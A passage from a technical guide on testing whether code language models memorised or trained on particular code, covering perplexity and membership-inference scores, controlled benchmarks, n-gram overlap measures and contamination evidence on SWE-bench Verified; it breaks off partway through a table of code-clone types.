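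The forgetting baseline includes tokens that the model would have predicted correctly without ever seeing the batch, so it doesn't measure retention alone. It was higher for larger models, which Tirumala and colleagues interpret as less forgetting, but larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't seen. Training on the batch several times in a row also raised the baseline, by about a percentage point in their smallest model, and this is better evidence of retention. The experiments used Wikipedia text, and the effect may be larger or smaller for code.

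Alongside perplexity, it makes sense to report *n-gram accuracy*, which is how often the model produces the next n tokens exactly, given the preceding text. Tirumala and colleagues' measure is the case where n = 1. N-gram accuracy needs the same controls as perplexity.

### A practical set of controls

A tester who can't retrain the model can still rule out many of the ordinary explanations for a low perplexity:

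1. Remove licence headers, import blocks and generated files, such as lock files, minified JavaScript and the output of interface compilers. Take out long tables and numbered series as well. If a header is itself the subject of the test, score it separately.
2. Search the available corpora for copies of what remains, including renamed ones. With many copies, perplexity says little about whether the model memorised the code, and most reference models will have seen it too.
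3. Collect unseen code that matches the snippet in language, length and purpose, and preferably comes from the same project. It should date from after the model's training data ends, and the tester should check that it isn't a revised version of older code. For a fine-tuned model, files held out from the same repository are ideal.
4. Score the snippet and the matched code with both the tested model and a reference model trained on different data.

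The last two steps work best together. In this invented example, all the figures are NLLs:

| | Tested model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snippet | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.35 |
| Matched unseen code (average) | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The tested model beats the reference by 0.35 on the snippet. It also beats the reference by 0.15 on code that neither model has seen, because it is the better model, so only the remaining 0.20 could be due to memorisation.

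Whether 0.20 is a lot depends on how much the matched snippets vary. If 12 out of 100 have a difference of −0.35 or lower, the result is unremarkable. If none do, memorisation becomes a much better explanation, and the tester should look at which tokens produce the gap. A gap concentrated on an odd variable name or an arbitrary constant is stronger evidence of memorisation than an equal gap spread over brackets and keywords.

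## Testing whether a score can tell seen code from unseen code

A tester who finds a suspicious gap between the scores of a snippet and matched unseen code still needs to know how often such a gap is a false alarm. To find out, the tester computes the score for snippets known to be in the training data (members) and snippets known not to be (non-members), then checks how well the scores separate the two groups.

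### AUC and false alarms

The usual summary is the AUC, which compares every member with every non-member. Suppose three members have perplexities of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4, and three non-members have perplexities of 1.5, 2.1 and 2.8. The member has the lower perplexity in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

Researchers report two rates to show how many mistakes a test makes at a given threshold, which the AUC doesn't show. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Researchers often set the threshold so that the test flags 1% of non-members, then report the true positive rate, which would also be 1% for random guessing.

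Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms if the model trained on few of the snippets. Suppose a company checks 10,000 snippets, of which the model has seen 10%, using a test that catches 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members. Of the 190 flagged snippets, only 100 (53%) were in the training data. If the model had seen just 1% of the snippets, the same test would flag 10 members and 99 non-members, and only 9% of its flags would be right. In general, if π is the share of members,

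$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi\times\text{true positive rate}}{\pi\times\text{true positive rate}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate}}$$

For a closed model nobody outside the company knows π, so a tester should work this out for several plausible values.

Both measures need plenty of snippets. An AUC near 0.5 is uncertain by about ±0.06 with 200 members and 200 non-members, and by about ±0.025 with 1,000 of each. The true positive rate is less stable, because with only 100 non-members, one unusual snippet sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

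### Python functions from before and after StarCoder's cutoff

In *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao and colleagues used dates to decide which code a model had seen. They sampled 384 Python functions for each year from 2018 to 2023, 2,304 in all, with an average length of about 16 lines. Functions dated up to March 2022 came from The Stack, and newer ones came from GitHub repositories created after that month. StarCoder's training data ends in March 2022, so it should not have seen any of the 2023 functions. The team also scored two benchmarks, HumanEval and CoderEval, and rewritten versions of the 2021 functions.

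The six scores tested were perplexity, lowercased perplexity, a zlib score, and Min-K% with K set to 5, 10 and 20. None clearly separated the groups. StarCoder's mean perplexity ranged from 3.37 for the 2023 functions to 5.17 for CoderEval, and its lowercased perplexity from 4.06 to 6.41 for the same two groups. CoderEval came out in January 2023, so the most and least predictable groups were both code that StarCoder should not have seen. Results for the other code models were similar.

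Cao and colleagues compared groups and didn't report an AUC, so their results don't rule out a weak signal in individual functions. But a tester who flagged low-perplexity functions as seen code would probably have flagged the 2023 functions more often than the ones StarCoder trained on.

Either the scores can't tell seen code from unseen code, or the dates are bad labels for which code was seen. Other results from the same experiment suggest that the 2023 code was easier. StarCoder correctly completed the last statement of 34.1% of the 2023 functions, compared with 27.3% to 30.7% for the earlier years. The team also took an extra sample from after October 2023, which was newer than the training data of any of the eight models they tested. All eight did better on it than on any year from 2018 to 2022, which can't be because they had seen those exact functions.

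Cao and colleagues suspect that the 2023 functions looked more familiar than the older ones because of AI assistants, but they didn't test this explanation. They cite GitHub's claim from June 2022 that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of its users' code in languages such as Python. Code written by one model is likely to be predictable to another. Programmers also copy old code into new repositories, so a repository's creation date is a poor guide to the age of its contents. Copying could make the 2023 functions look as familiar as the older ones, but it doesn't easily explain why they looked more familiar.

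The sampling may have contributed too. The newer functions came only from repositories with more than 50 stars, while the older ones came from repositories of any popularity. But part of the 2022 sample also came from starred repositories, and StarCoder's completion accuracy was lowest for that year.

Whatever the cause, the predictability of code changed enough from year to year to hide any effect of training on it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the scores would work with better-chosen non-members.

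### Non-members that differ in more than membership

A difference between the groups can also make a useless score look good. Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K% on old Wikipedia articles and articles from 2023 onwards. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers separated the same kind of data without a language model. Their simple classifier looked only at which words each article contained, and it identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published score. An AUC on such data may therefore mostly measure the age of the text.

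Code also contains clues to its age. Python's `match` statement arrived in 2021, so a file that uses it is very unlikely to be in a corpus from 2020. A model trained on that corpus would also predict the new syntax poorly, so its perplexity would appear to detect non-members.

The standard check is a *blind baseline*, a simple classifier trained on the text of some of the members and non-members and tested on the rest. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model, and a high AUC for perplexity on the same groups is weak evidence that perplexity can tell seen code from unseen code.

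Removing duplicates can create this kind of difference and may explain an early result that looked promising for code. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five scores on Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its test data. For most kinds of text, AUCs were close to 0.5, but for GitHub files they were 0.63 to 0.71 with plain loss and 0.65 to 0.72 with the zlib score.

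This is odd because non-members that overlap more with the training data should be harder to separate from members, and the GitHub non-members overlapped the most. On average, 76.9% of their word 7-grams occurred in the training data, compared with 32.5% for Wikipedia non-members.

The selection of non-members is a likely explanation. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that shared too many n-grams with the training data. In code, such a filter removes a lot of boilerplate and leaves unusual files that are harder for any model to predict. Wang and colleagues argue that such one-sided filtering changes the non-members, and report that a blind classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some parts of the benchmark.

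The reference-model results fit this explanation. This score did worse than plain loss on GitHub files at every model size, although it was the best score on most other text. If the non-members were just harder to predict, a reference model would correct for that and the apparent signal would shrink. The reference model may also have trained on the same GitHub files, which would also shrink the signal.

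Maity and colleagues avoid dates altogether by making their own non-members. Their members are Python snippets from Stack Overflow answers, and a program alters each one at random in one of five ways:

| Share of snippets | Change |
|---|---|
| 40% | Add redundant logic or deliberately break the code's logic |
| 25% | Rewrite it in the style of another language or framework, such as Java or C++ |
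| 15% | Rename variables and functions, and change or remove comments |
| 15% | Change the formatting and reorder blocks |
| 5% | Replace it with something new, such as a database query or a configuration script |

The best AUC was 0.713, for DistilGPT-2, a small model from the GPT-2 family. GPT-5's was 0.566. The original snippets were somewhat easier for the models to predict than the altered ones, but this doesn't show that the models had trained on the originals. A model that had seen neither would probably also predict working Python more easily than deliberately broken Python.

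Maity and colleagues checked that their non-members were new by comparing the structure of 500 pairs, and found an average distance of 0.996, where 1 is the maximum. But this large distance makes the AUC harder to interpret, because a classifier could probably recognise much of the Java from its semicolons and braces. They report no blind baseline.

The low AUCs are also hard to interpret. Models often find Java easier to predict than Python, so translating a snippet into Java could make it look more familiar and lower the AUC. Maity and colleagues suggest that commercial models scored lower because of privacy protections, but they tested those models on only about 200 snippets per group, so GPT-5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. They also assume that all nine models were trained on the Stack Overflow answers.

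Their second experiment is relevant to the Copilot explanation. Five groups of students shared their notebooks and chatbot logs, and the Min-K% method separated AI-written from student-written code with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.64. This weakly supports the idea that AI-written code scores like seen code even on a model that has never trained on it.

### Benchmarks with better controls

Several projects from 2026 built their groups more carefully. Wang and colleagues used the order in which a model sees its training data. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the text just before a checkpoint should be much like the text just after it. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, drawing 1,000 members from the earlier steps and 1,000 non-members from the next 1,500 steps.

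Blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 on this split, so it appears to be clean. Six published scores also had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 across five model sizes. On the larger OLMo 7B, the best score had an AUC of 0.52. The text was mostly English from the web, and Wang and colleagues note that the scores might still work on the Pile's GitHub files.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. Their data came from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They also discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its token 13-grams occurred in the training data. Blind classifiers again did no better than guessing. Across nine kinds of data, the best score that needed no labelled examples was zlib, with an average AUC of 0.68.

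The code results cover Python and Java, with 156 files in each group. Averaged over nearly all the methods, the AUC was 0.56 for Python and 0.59 for Java. For the methods that worked best overall, it was 0.59 and 0.64. The same methods averaged 0.88 on a set of school maths problems. The code sample is small, so these code AUCs could easily be off by several hundredths. The groups also differ slightly in quality, because the members only just passed OLMo 2's quality filter and the non-members only just failed it.

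Shi, Xiang and colleagues then repeated the test without matching the groups. For the code files, this lowered Min-K%++'s AUC by 0.16. For web pages about maths, it raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31. A poor choice of members and non-members can therefore make a score seem better or worse at detecting seen text than it is.

The largest controlled test on code is the competition described in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*. The organisers used whole files in Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust. Members (files in the training data) came from a subset of The Stack v2, and non-members came from The Heap, a dataset with exact and near-duplicates of The Stack v2 removed. To prevent keywords from revealing which group a file belonged to, the organisers trained a blind classifier and kept only the files it misclassified.

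On StarCoder2-3B, plain loss had an AUC of 0.594 and Min-K% 0.597. The winning entry, SERSEM, reached 0.773 by also using the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model itself and not just its output probabilities. It scored almost as high, 0.753, on Mellum, which the competitors had not been able to practise on.

SERSEM's result is the best of these for code, but some of it may come from differences between the two source datasets. The method gives extra weight to comments and odd formatting, and a keyword filter wouldn't remove every difference in style. The Mellum test doesn't rule this out, because the organisers built its groups in the same way.

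Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, though not on code, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair for the model to train on. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, had already published a run on the same data without the insertions, which provides an almost perfect reference model.

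The main test used 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once. With the near-perfect reference, the AUC was 0.767, but the test caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, if 5% of the tested documents were members, only 17% of the flagged documents would be members. An ordinary tester would have to use a reference like the checkpoint from before this stage of training, which lowered the AUC to 0.603.

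The table compares the AUCs from these experiments. The scores in the middle columns need no reference model.

| Experiment | Material | NLL or perplexity | Min-K% | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, Pythia 12B | GitHub files from the Pile | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 (zlib) |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | Mixed text from the Pile | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 (NLL) |
| Shi, Xiang and colleagues, average for OLMo 2 | Nine kinds of data, including code | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 (zlib) |
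| *The Poisoned Chalice*, StarCoder2-3B | Code files in five languages | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.77 (SERSEM) |
| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.82 (Min-K% and the near-perfect reference) |

Perplexity or Min-K% should reach an AUC of about 0.6 on code files that the model saw once or twice. That is better than guessing, but far too weak to support a claim about one file.

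A stronger method doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to run one of the most powerful known tests on models of up to a billion parameters. The test detected members of the training set, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

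Repetition helps much more. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight, though each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs. Duan and colleagues also found that AUCs rose as a model made more passes through its data. Widely copied code should therefore be the easiest to detect, but its membership is also the hardest to define.

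### When the training data contains near-copies

Suppose a model was trained on a copy of a function with some names changed, but not on the original. An exact-match rule would classify the original as unseen, although the model may predict it almost as well as the copy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how near-copies affect membership inference in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They used news articles, which often appear in several outlets with small edits. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B many times, varying whether the training data included an article and whether it included the article's near-copies. For each article, they set a threshold that should have given a 1% false positive rate. When the training data contained near-copies but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time.

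The threshold failed because Liu, Liu and colleagues had set it in the usual way, using models that had seen neither the article nor its near-copies. The table shows a simpler version of the test, with a single threshold for all articles and an intended false positive rate of 5%. The last column uses a stricter threshold that accounts for near-copies.

| In the training data | Flagged, usual threshold | Flagged, stricter threshold |
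|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor near-copies | 5% | 5% or less |
| The article only | 34% | 0% |
| Near-copies only | 88% | 5% |
| Both | 99% | 17% |

The stricter threshold prevents most false alarms, but it also misses most of the articles that really were in the training data.

Removing duplicates before training didn't help much. The team discarded near-copies with a similarity of 0.80 or more and trained again, but looser copies remained. The test still flagged 92% to 99% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had such copies in it, when the intended false-alarm rate was 5%. For paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, the false-alarm rate was 10%.

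When near-copies were always in the training data, it was still partly possible to detect whether the exact article was there too, with an AUC of 0.75. But this requires the tester to know what the near-copies are. For an article with eight near-copies, the false positive rate was 70% when the tester accounted for only one of them and 6% when the tester accounted for four.

The effect may be weaker in ordinary pretraining, where one article or file is a far smaller part of the data. But near-copies are very common in code. Suppose a developer publishes a parser under a copyleft licence, and others copy it into projects with permissive licences. A high score could be good evidence that a model trained on some version of the parser, but not that it trained on the developer's own file. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that testers who can't rule out near-copies report exposure to the whole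 family of versions and give no verdict on the exact text. Proof about one particular file has to come from the training data or the company's records.

The family is usually the more useful unit for benchmark contamination, because a model that trained on a lightly edited solution has an unfair advantage on the problem even if it didn't train on the original.

### Testing a whole repository or dataset

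Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only when the tester has many documents whose weak individual results can be combined into a strong one.

The OLMo 2 experiment shows why. For each document, Banaei and colleagues measured how much higher its average log-probability per token was under their model than under the reference. On average, this gain was 0.0221 larger for the inserted document than for its partner. The difference varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so a single pair proves little. But the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, and for 13 pairs

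$$\frac{0.0221}{0.0309/\sqrt{13}}\approx 2.6$$

The expected difference is then 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the test would detect training on the collection about 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The same test needed 87 pairs with the earlier checkpoint as the reference.

A company may want to know whether a model was trained on its repository without needing to identify the individual files. A positive result wouldn't mean that the model saw every file. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full contamination, where the model has seen every item in a dataset, from partial contamination, where it has seen at least one.

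Adding more files reduces random noise but doesn't correct for badly chosen non-members. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.042 per token, because the new model had trained on similar papers. This was nearly twice the effect of training on the paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Comparing a company's repository with unrelated code could lead to the same mistake.

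As with a single snippet, the best comparison is unseen code from the same project. But files from one project share names and coding style, so 13 of them provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated documents.

*RepoMark* (2025), which presents a method for auditing code models, points out that a tester without code known to be in the training data and code known to be outside it can't guarantee what share of positive results are false. A company can create its own comparison with random constants, like the inserted number in *The Secret Sharer*. Before publishing a repository, it could generate two sets of constants for its test files, flip a coin to decide which set to publish, and later compare a model's perplexity on the two.

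## Measuring n-gram overlap in the code a model writes

Testers without the training data or the token probabilities can still prompt the model and compare the code it writes with the suspected source.

The prompt must not reveal the code that the model is being tested on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave a model passages and told it to repeat them, and it reproduced passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere equally often. A model with web access may also look up the source, so the tester should switch that access off.

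### How to count matches

To compute *n-gram accuracy*, the tester picks several positions in the snippet, gives the model the real text before each one, and checks whether its next n tokens are all correct:

$$\text{n-gram accuracy}=\frac{\text{positions where the next } n \text{ tokens match exactly}}{\text{positions tested}}$$

Ramos and colleagues use n = 5 on bug benchmarks. Tests of whether training data can be extracted from a model use longer sequences of tokens. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the common version gives the model 50 tokens from the training data and requires the next 50 it generates to match the original.

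*Output overlap* is the share of n-grams in the model's code that also occur in the source, wherever they occur:

$$\text{output overlap}=\frac{\sum_g \min\left(c_{\text{output}}(g),\,c_{\text{source}}(g)\right)}{\sum_g c_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

Here c is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in each text. Taking the smaller count, called *clipping*, stops a model from scoring highly by repeating one familiar line.

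*Containment* is the share of one text's n-grams found in another. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the term for the share of the model's code found in the source, which is the same formula as output overlap. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* and Yin and colleagues divide by the length of the source instead, so they measure how much of the source the model reproduced.

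Suppose this invented function is the suspected source:

```python
def fire(kiln, step):
    kiln.heat(step, 900)
    kiln.cool(step, 20)
```

It has 26 tokens if each name, number, symbol and line break counts as one and indentation is ignored, which gives 22 5-grams.

| What the model writes | Share of output found in source | Share of source found in output |
|---|---|---|
| `kiln.cool(step, 20)` | 4/4 = 100% | 4/22 = 18% |
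| The same call with a line break after the opening bracket | 0/5 = 0% | 0/22 = 0% |
| The same call on three successive lines | 6/22 = 27% | 6/22 = 27% |
| The whole function, in a file with 200 5-grams and no other matches | 22/200 = 11% | 22/22 = 100% |

The model copied the most in the last row, but that row has the second-lowest output overlap. In the third row, output overlap would be 73% without clipping.

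The line break removes every match because all the 5-grams in such a short call now contain it. One inserted token can break up to n − 1 matches, so a 22-token passage split in the middle has no matching 12-grams left. Ignoring line breaks solves this particular problem.

### Reproducing functions from SWE-bench Verified

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used output overlap to look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally, a model gets the issue and the repository and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

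In their function-reproduction task, Liang and colleagues gave the model the issue and the affected files, but removed every function that the real fix had changed. The model had to write those functions in one attempt, given their names but not their parameters, their documentation or the rest of the repository. They then measured the clipped 5-gram overlap between the model's functions and the fixed ones.

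They repeated this on other tasks, including 200 from the original SWE-bench that are not in Verified, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects. The table shows five of the eight models. Its last column comes from a separate prefix-completion task.

| Model | Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Other Python projects | Exact matches on Verified |
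|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 28.7% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6% | 26.2% | 16.5% | 11.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 11.7% |

All eight models had more overlap on Verified than on the newer issues. The 18.2% comes from newer issues in the same projects, although the paper's text describes it as a result from outside the SWE-bench ecosystem.

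For prefix completion, the model received only the lines before each place the fix changed, with no issue text, and had to continue the code. A task counted as a match if the model reproduced at least one changed passage from the real fix exactly. This happened on 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks.

Those percentages don't show how much code the models recalled, because a single matching line is enough if the fix changed only one line at that place. A fix with many separate changes also gives the model more chances to match. Even o3-mini, which had almost no overlap on whole functions, matched 11.7% of tasks, so some of the matches are probably easy guesses. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so there are no figures for newer code to compare these with.

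### Other explanations for the higher overlap

The tasks differ in more than age. Human reviewers had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should help a model write something close to the real fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the issue text or comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench fixes.

Correct fixes also tend to resemble each other, so a model that programs better may have higher overlap without having memorised anything. The degree of resemblance depends on the task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared models' successful test suites with the reference versions and found that they typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. A small fix to an existing function leaves much less room for variety.

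Liang and colleagues tried to address this by also measuring overlap with the old, buggy version of each function. On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output overlapped 6.2 points more with the fixed code than with the buggy code, but on the newer issues it overlapped 2.0 points more with the buggy code. They conclude that the model had memorised the older fixes and had not seen the newer ones.

This may indicate memorisation, but a model that solved the issue without having memorised the fix would also write code closer to it. The same pattern could appear if the newer issues were harder.

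The figures also imply that Claude 4 Opus had 28.7% overlap with the buggy code on Verified and 20.2% on the newer issues. This 8.5-point gap is about half of the 16.7-point gap in the table, and it can't come from memorising the fixes, because the buggy code predates them. The model may have memorised the older repositories, or the functions in Verified may be easier to guess.

Claude 4 Opus could also have trained on some of the newer issues. Most of them date from after the collection of the original SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, but the model came out in May 2025. If it did train on them, the true gap between seen and unseen fixes is larger than the measured one. A better comparison would use only solutions that pass the hidden tests, on old and new functions matched for length and difficulty.

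Comparing models by output overlap is even riskier, because the metric divides by the length of the model's output. A model that adds long comments or extra error handling scores lower even if it has memorised just as much.

### How people now regard SWE-bench Verified

More direct evidence of contamination came later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models on each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not leaked too much in the strongest cases.

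Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the corrected pattern for checking usernames in Django, a web framework, along with the exact line numbers of the change. A model is very unlikely to guess those line numbers.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and an oddly worded comment from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those lines were in Astropy's public code until the fix deleted them, so the quotation is strong evidence that the model memorised part of Astropy. It is much weaker evidence that the model trained on the fix, although OpenAI presents it as recall of the fix.

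In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each issue to a model bit by bit and look for details that the prompt had not yet given. For every model tested, they found signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model correctly named a file or function, which a model familiar with the project could sometimes work out from the issue.

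OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and flawed tasks. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to that benchmark, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

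Anthropic continued to report Verified scores but started to screen them for memorised solutions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using a Claude model to estimate the probability that each solution was memorised. The model raises its estimate for verbatim code and distinctive comments, and discounts overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If a problem is flagged for one model, Anthropic removes it from every model's score.

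Researchers still use the benchmark, often to study contamination. Unscreened scores are now poor evidence for comparing leading models, because a few points could easily come from memorised fixes or faulty tests.

### Whole repositories written from a specification

In E2E-SWE, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, a model gets a written specification and an empty folder, and must build a complete program without internet access. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a public GitHub repository, but the specifications and hidden tests are new. To check for memorisation, Ding and colleagues measured the share of 12-grams in the model's code that also occur in the original repository, using one attempt per task.

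| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |

Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never went above 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result provides a baseline for how much correct solutions resemble each other. The model solved 61.2% of the tasks, but no more than 14.4% of its 12-grams matched the original on any of them. Programs written to the same specification evidently don't have to share many long stretches of text, so an overlap of 75% or more is hard to explain without memorisation.

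Models did not always solve tasks with high overlap. Claude Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on tasks with more than 50% overlap than on its other tasks. Claude Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Each model had only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks, so chance alone could easily produce a 10-point difference. The comparison also can't show whether memorisation helped, because the repositories that models remember may be harder to build than the rest.

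Overlap is measured as a share of the code the model writes, which helps explain how a model can copy heavily and still fail. Models usually wrote much less code than the original repository contained. If a model writes 2,000 lines of an 8,000-line project from memory, nearly all of its output may match the original, but three quarters of the project is missing. Low overlap can also be misleading, because a model could copy a 300-line file exactly into a 6,000-line program and score only about 5%.

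### Extracting training code

Researchers studied code models with exact continuation before these benchmarks existed. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They kept 1,000 passages for which the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono model could write the last 50 tokens from the first 100. They then made the test harder by giving each model only the middle 50 tokens.

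The largest version of CodeGen-Mono, with 16 billion parameters, completed 47% of the passages exactly, and the 6-billion-parameter version completed 38%. On a similar set of passages from the Pile, the text model GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 56% and Pythia 6.9B, also a text model, completed 73%.

Neither set measures how much of its training data a model memorised, because both contain only passages that some model had already completed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that code models memorise less than text models, but the comparison is weak because different models were used to select the two sets, and only the text set excluded openings that continue in more than one way in the corpus. Prashanth and colleagues' comparison of code and prose within the same models suggested the opposite.

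The 16-billion-parameter model completed 69% of the passages made up of dictionaries and similar data (93 of 135), but only 44% of the passages of program logic (296 of 679). *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a follow-up on StarCoder2, also found that data and licence text were the most likely to be memorised.

Later work added a reference model to account for code that is easy to guess. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3-32B complete Python functions from the data used in a late stage of its training. It reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word. The reference model, a checkpoint from before that stage, reproduced 1.2%, either because it had trained on similar copies or because the functions were predictable. Most of the matches are therefore not evidence of memorisation during the late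 stage.

Meeus and colleagues also ran the generated functions to check whether they behaved like the originals. Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of functions behaved like the originals but shared too little text with them for an overlap test to detect, and the reference model did not reproduce that behaviour. Some of these functions may match because further training made the models better at programming, but others contain arbitrary rules that would be hard to guess.

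### Why a match tells more than a miss

A long exact match in an unusual passage is strong evidence of memorisation because it has few other explanations. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls a sufficiently long match, even if near-verbatim, "overwhelming evidence" but says that short matches may be coincidence.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often short matches are wrongly taken as memorisation. OLMo 2 32B correctly wrote the next 10 tokens of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as it did for passages from its training data, so about a quarter of the apparent 10-token recalls were false positives.

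The best evidence that a model has memorised code is a match containing arbitrary constants, odd comments, spelling mistakes or strange names. A long match is not enough on its own, because a model can continue a simple template for hundreds of tokens.

For less obvious cases, Cooper and colleagues compare the snippet with N similar unseen texts, or *controls*, scored in exactly the same way:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as the snippet}}{N+1}$$

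Suppose a tester scores 199 unseen functions from the same project, and only one has an output overlap at least as high as the snippet's. Then p = 2/200 = 1%. If the snippet were also unseen and otherwise comparable, its overlap would rank this high at most 1% of the time.

Failing to find a match is very weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised a snippet, because the prompt may have been wrong. Later training can also hide what a model learned earlier. Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted 57.5% of their text passages from the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model before its training on code, but only 20.2% from the final Python version.

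A model can memorise a passage that testers are very unlikely ever to see it write. Cooper and colleagues found that, for 50-token passages from books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰ was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the passage, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. A tester who sampled a trillion continuations would have about one chance in 100 million of seeing such a passage.

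Yin and colleagues extracted more memorised text by training models further, rewarding them for reconstructing candidate texts. On three collections of prose, ordinary sampling separated seen from unseen text with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.82, and the extra training raised these to 0.61 to 0.92. The method requires the model's weights, so a tester who sees only a commercial model's output can't use it.

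## What happens to both measurements when code is rewritten

The same program can be written in many ways, and both n-gram overlap and perplexity depend on which version the tester uses. Rewriting a snippet without changing its behaviour shows what each measurement responds to.

Software engineers call matching pieces of code *clones*. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four standard types. The examples here are invented, and the original code is `t = sum(range(n + 1)); return t`.

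| Clone type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `t=sum(range(n+1)); return t  # total` |
| Type 2 | Also names and literal values | `s = sum(range(k + 1)); return s` |
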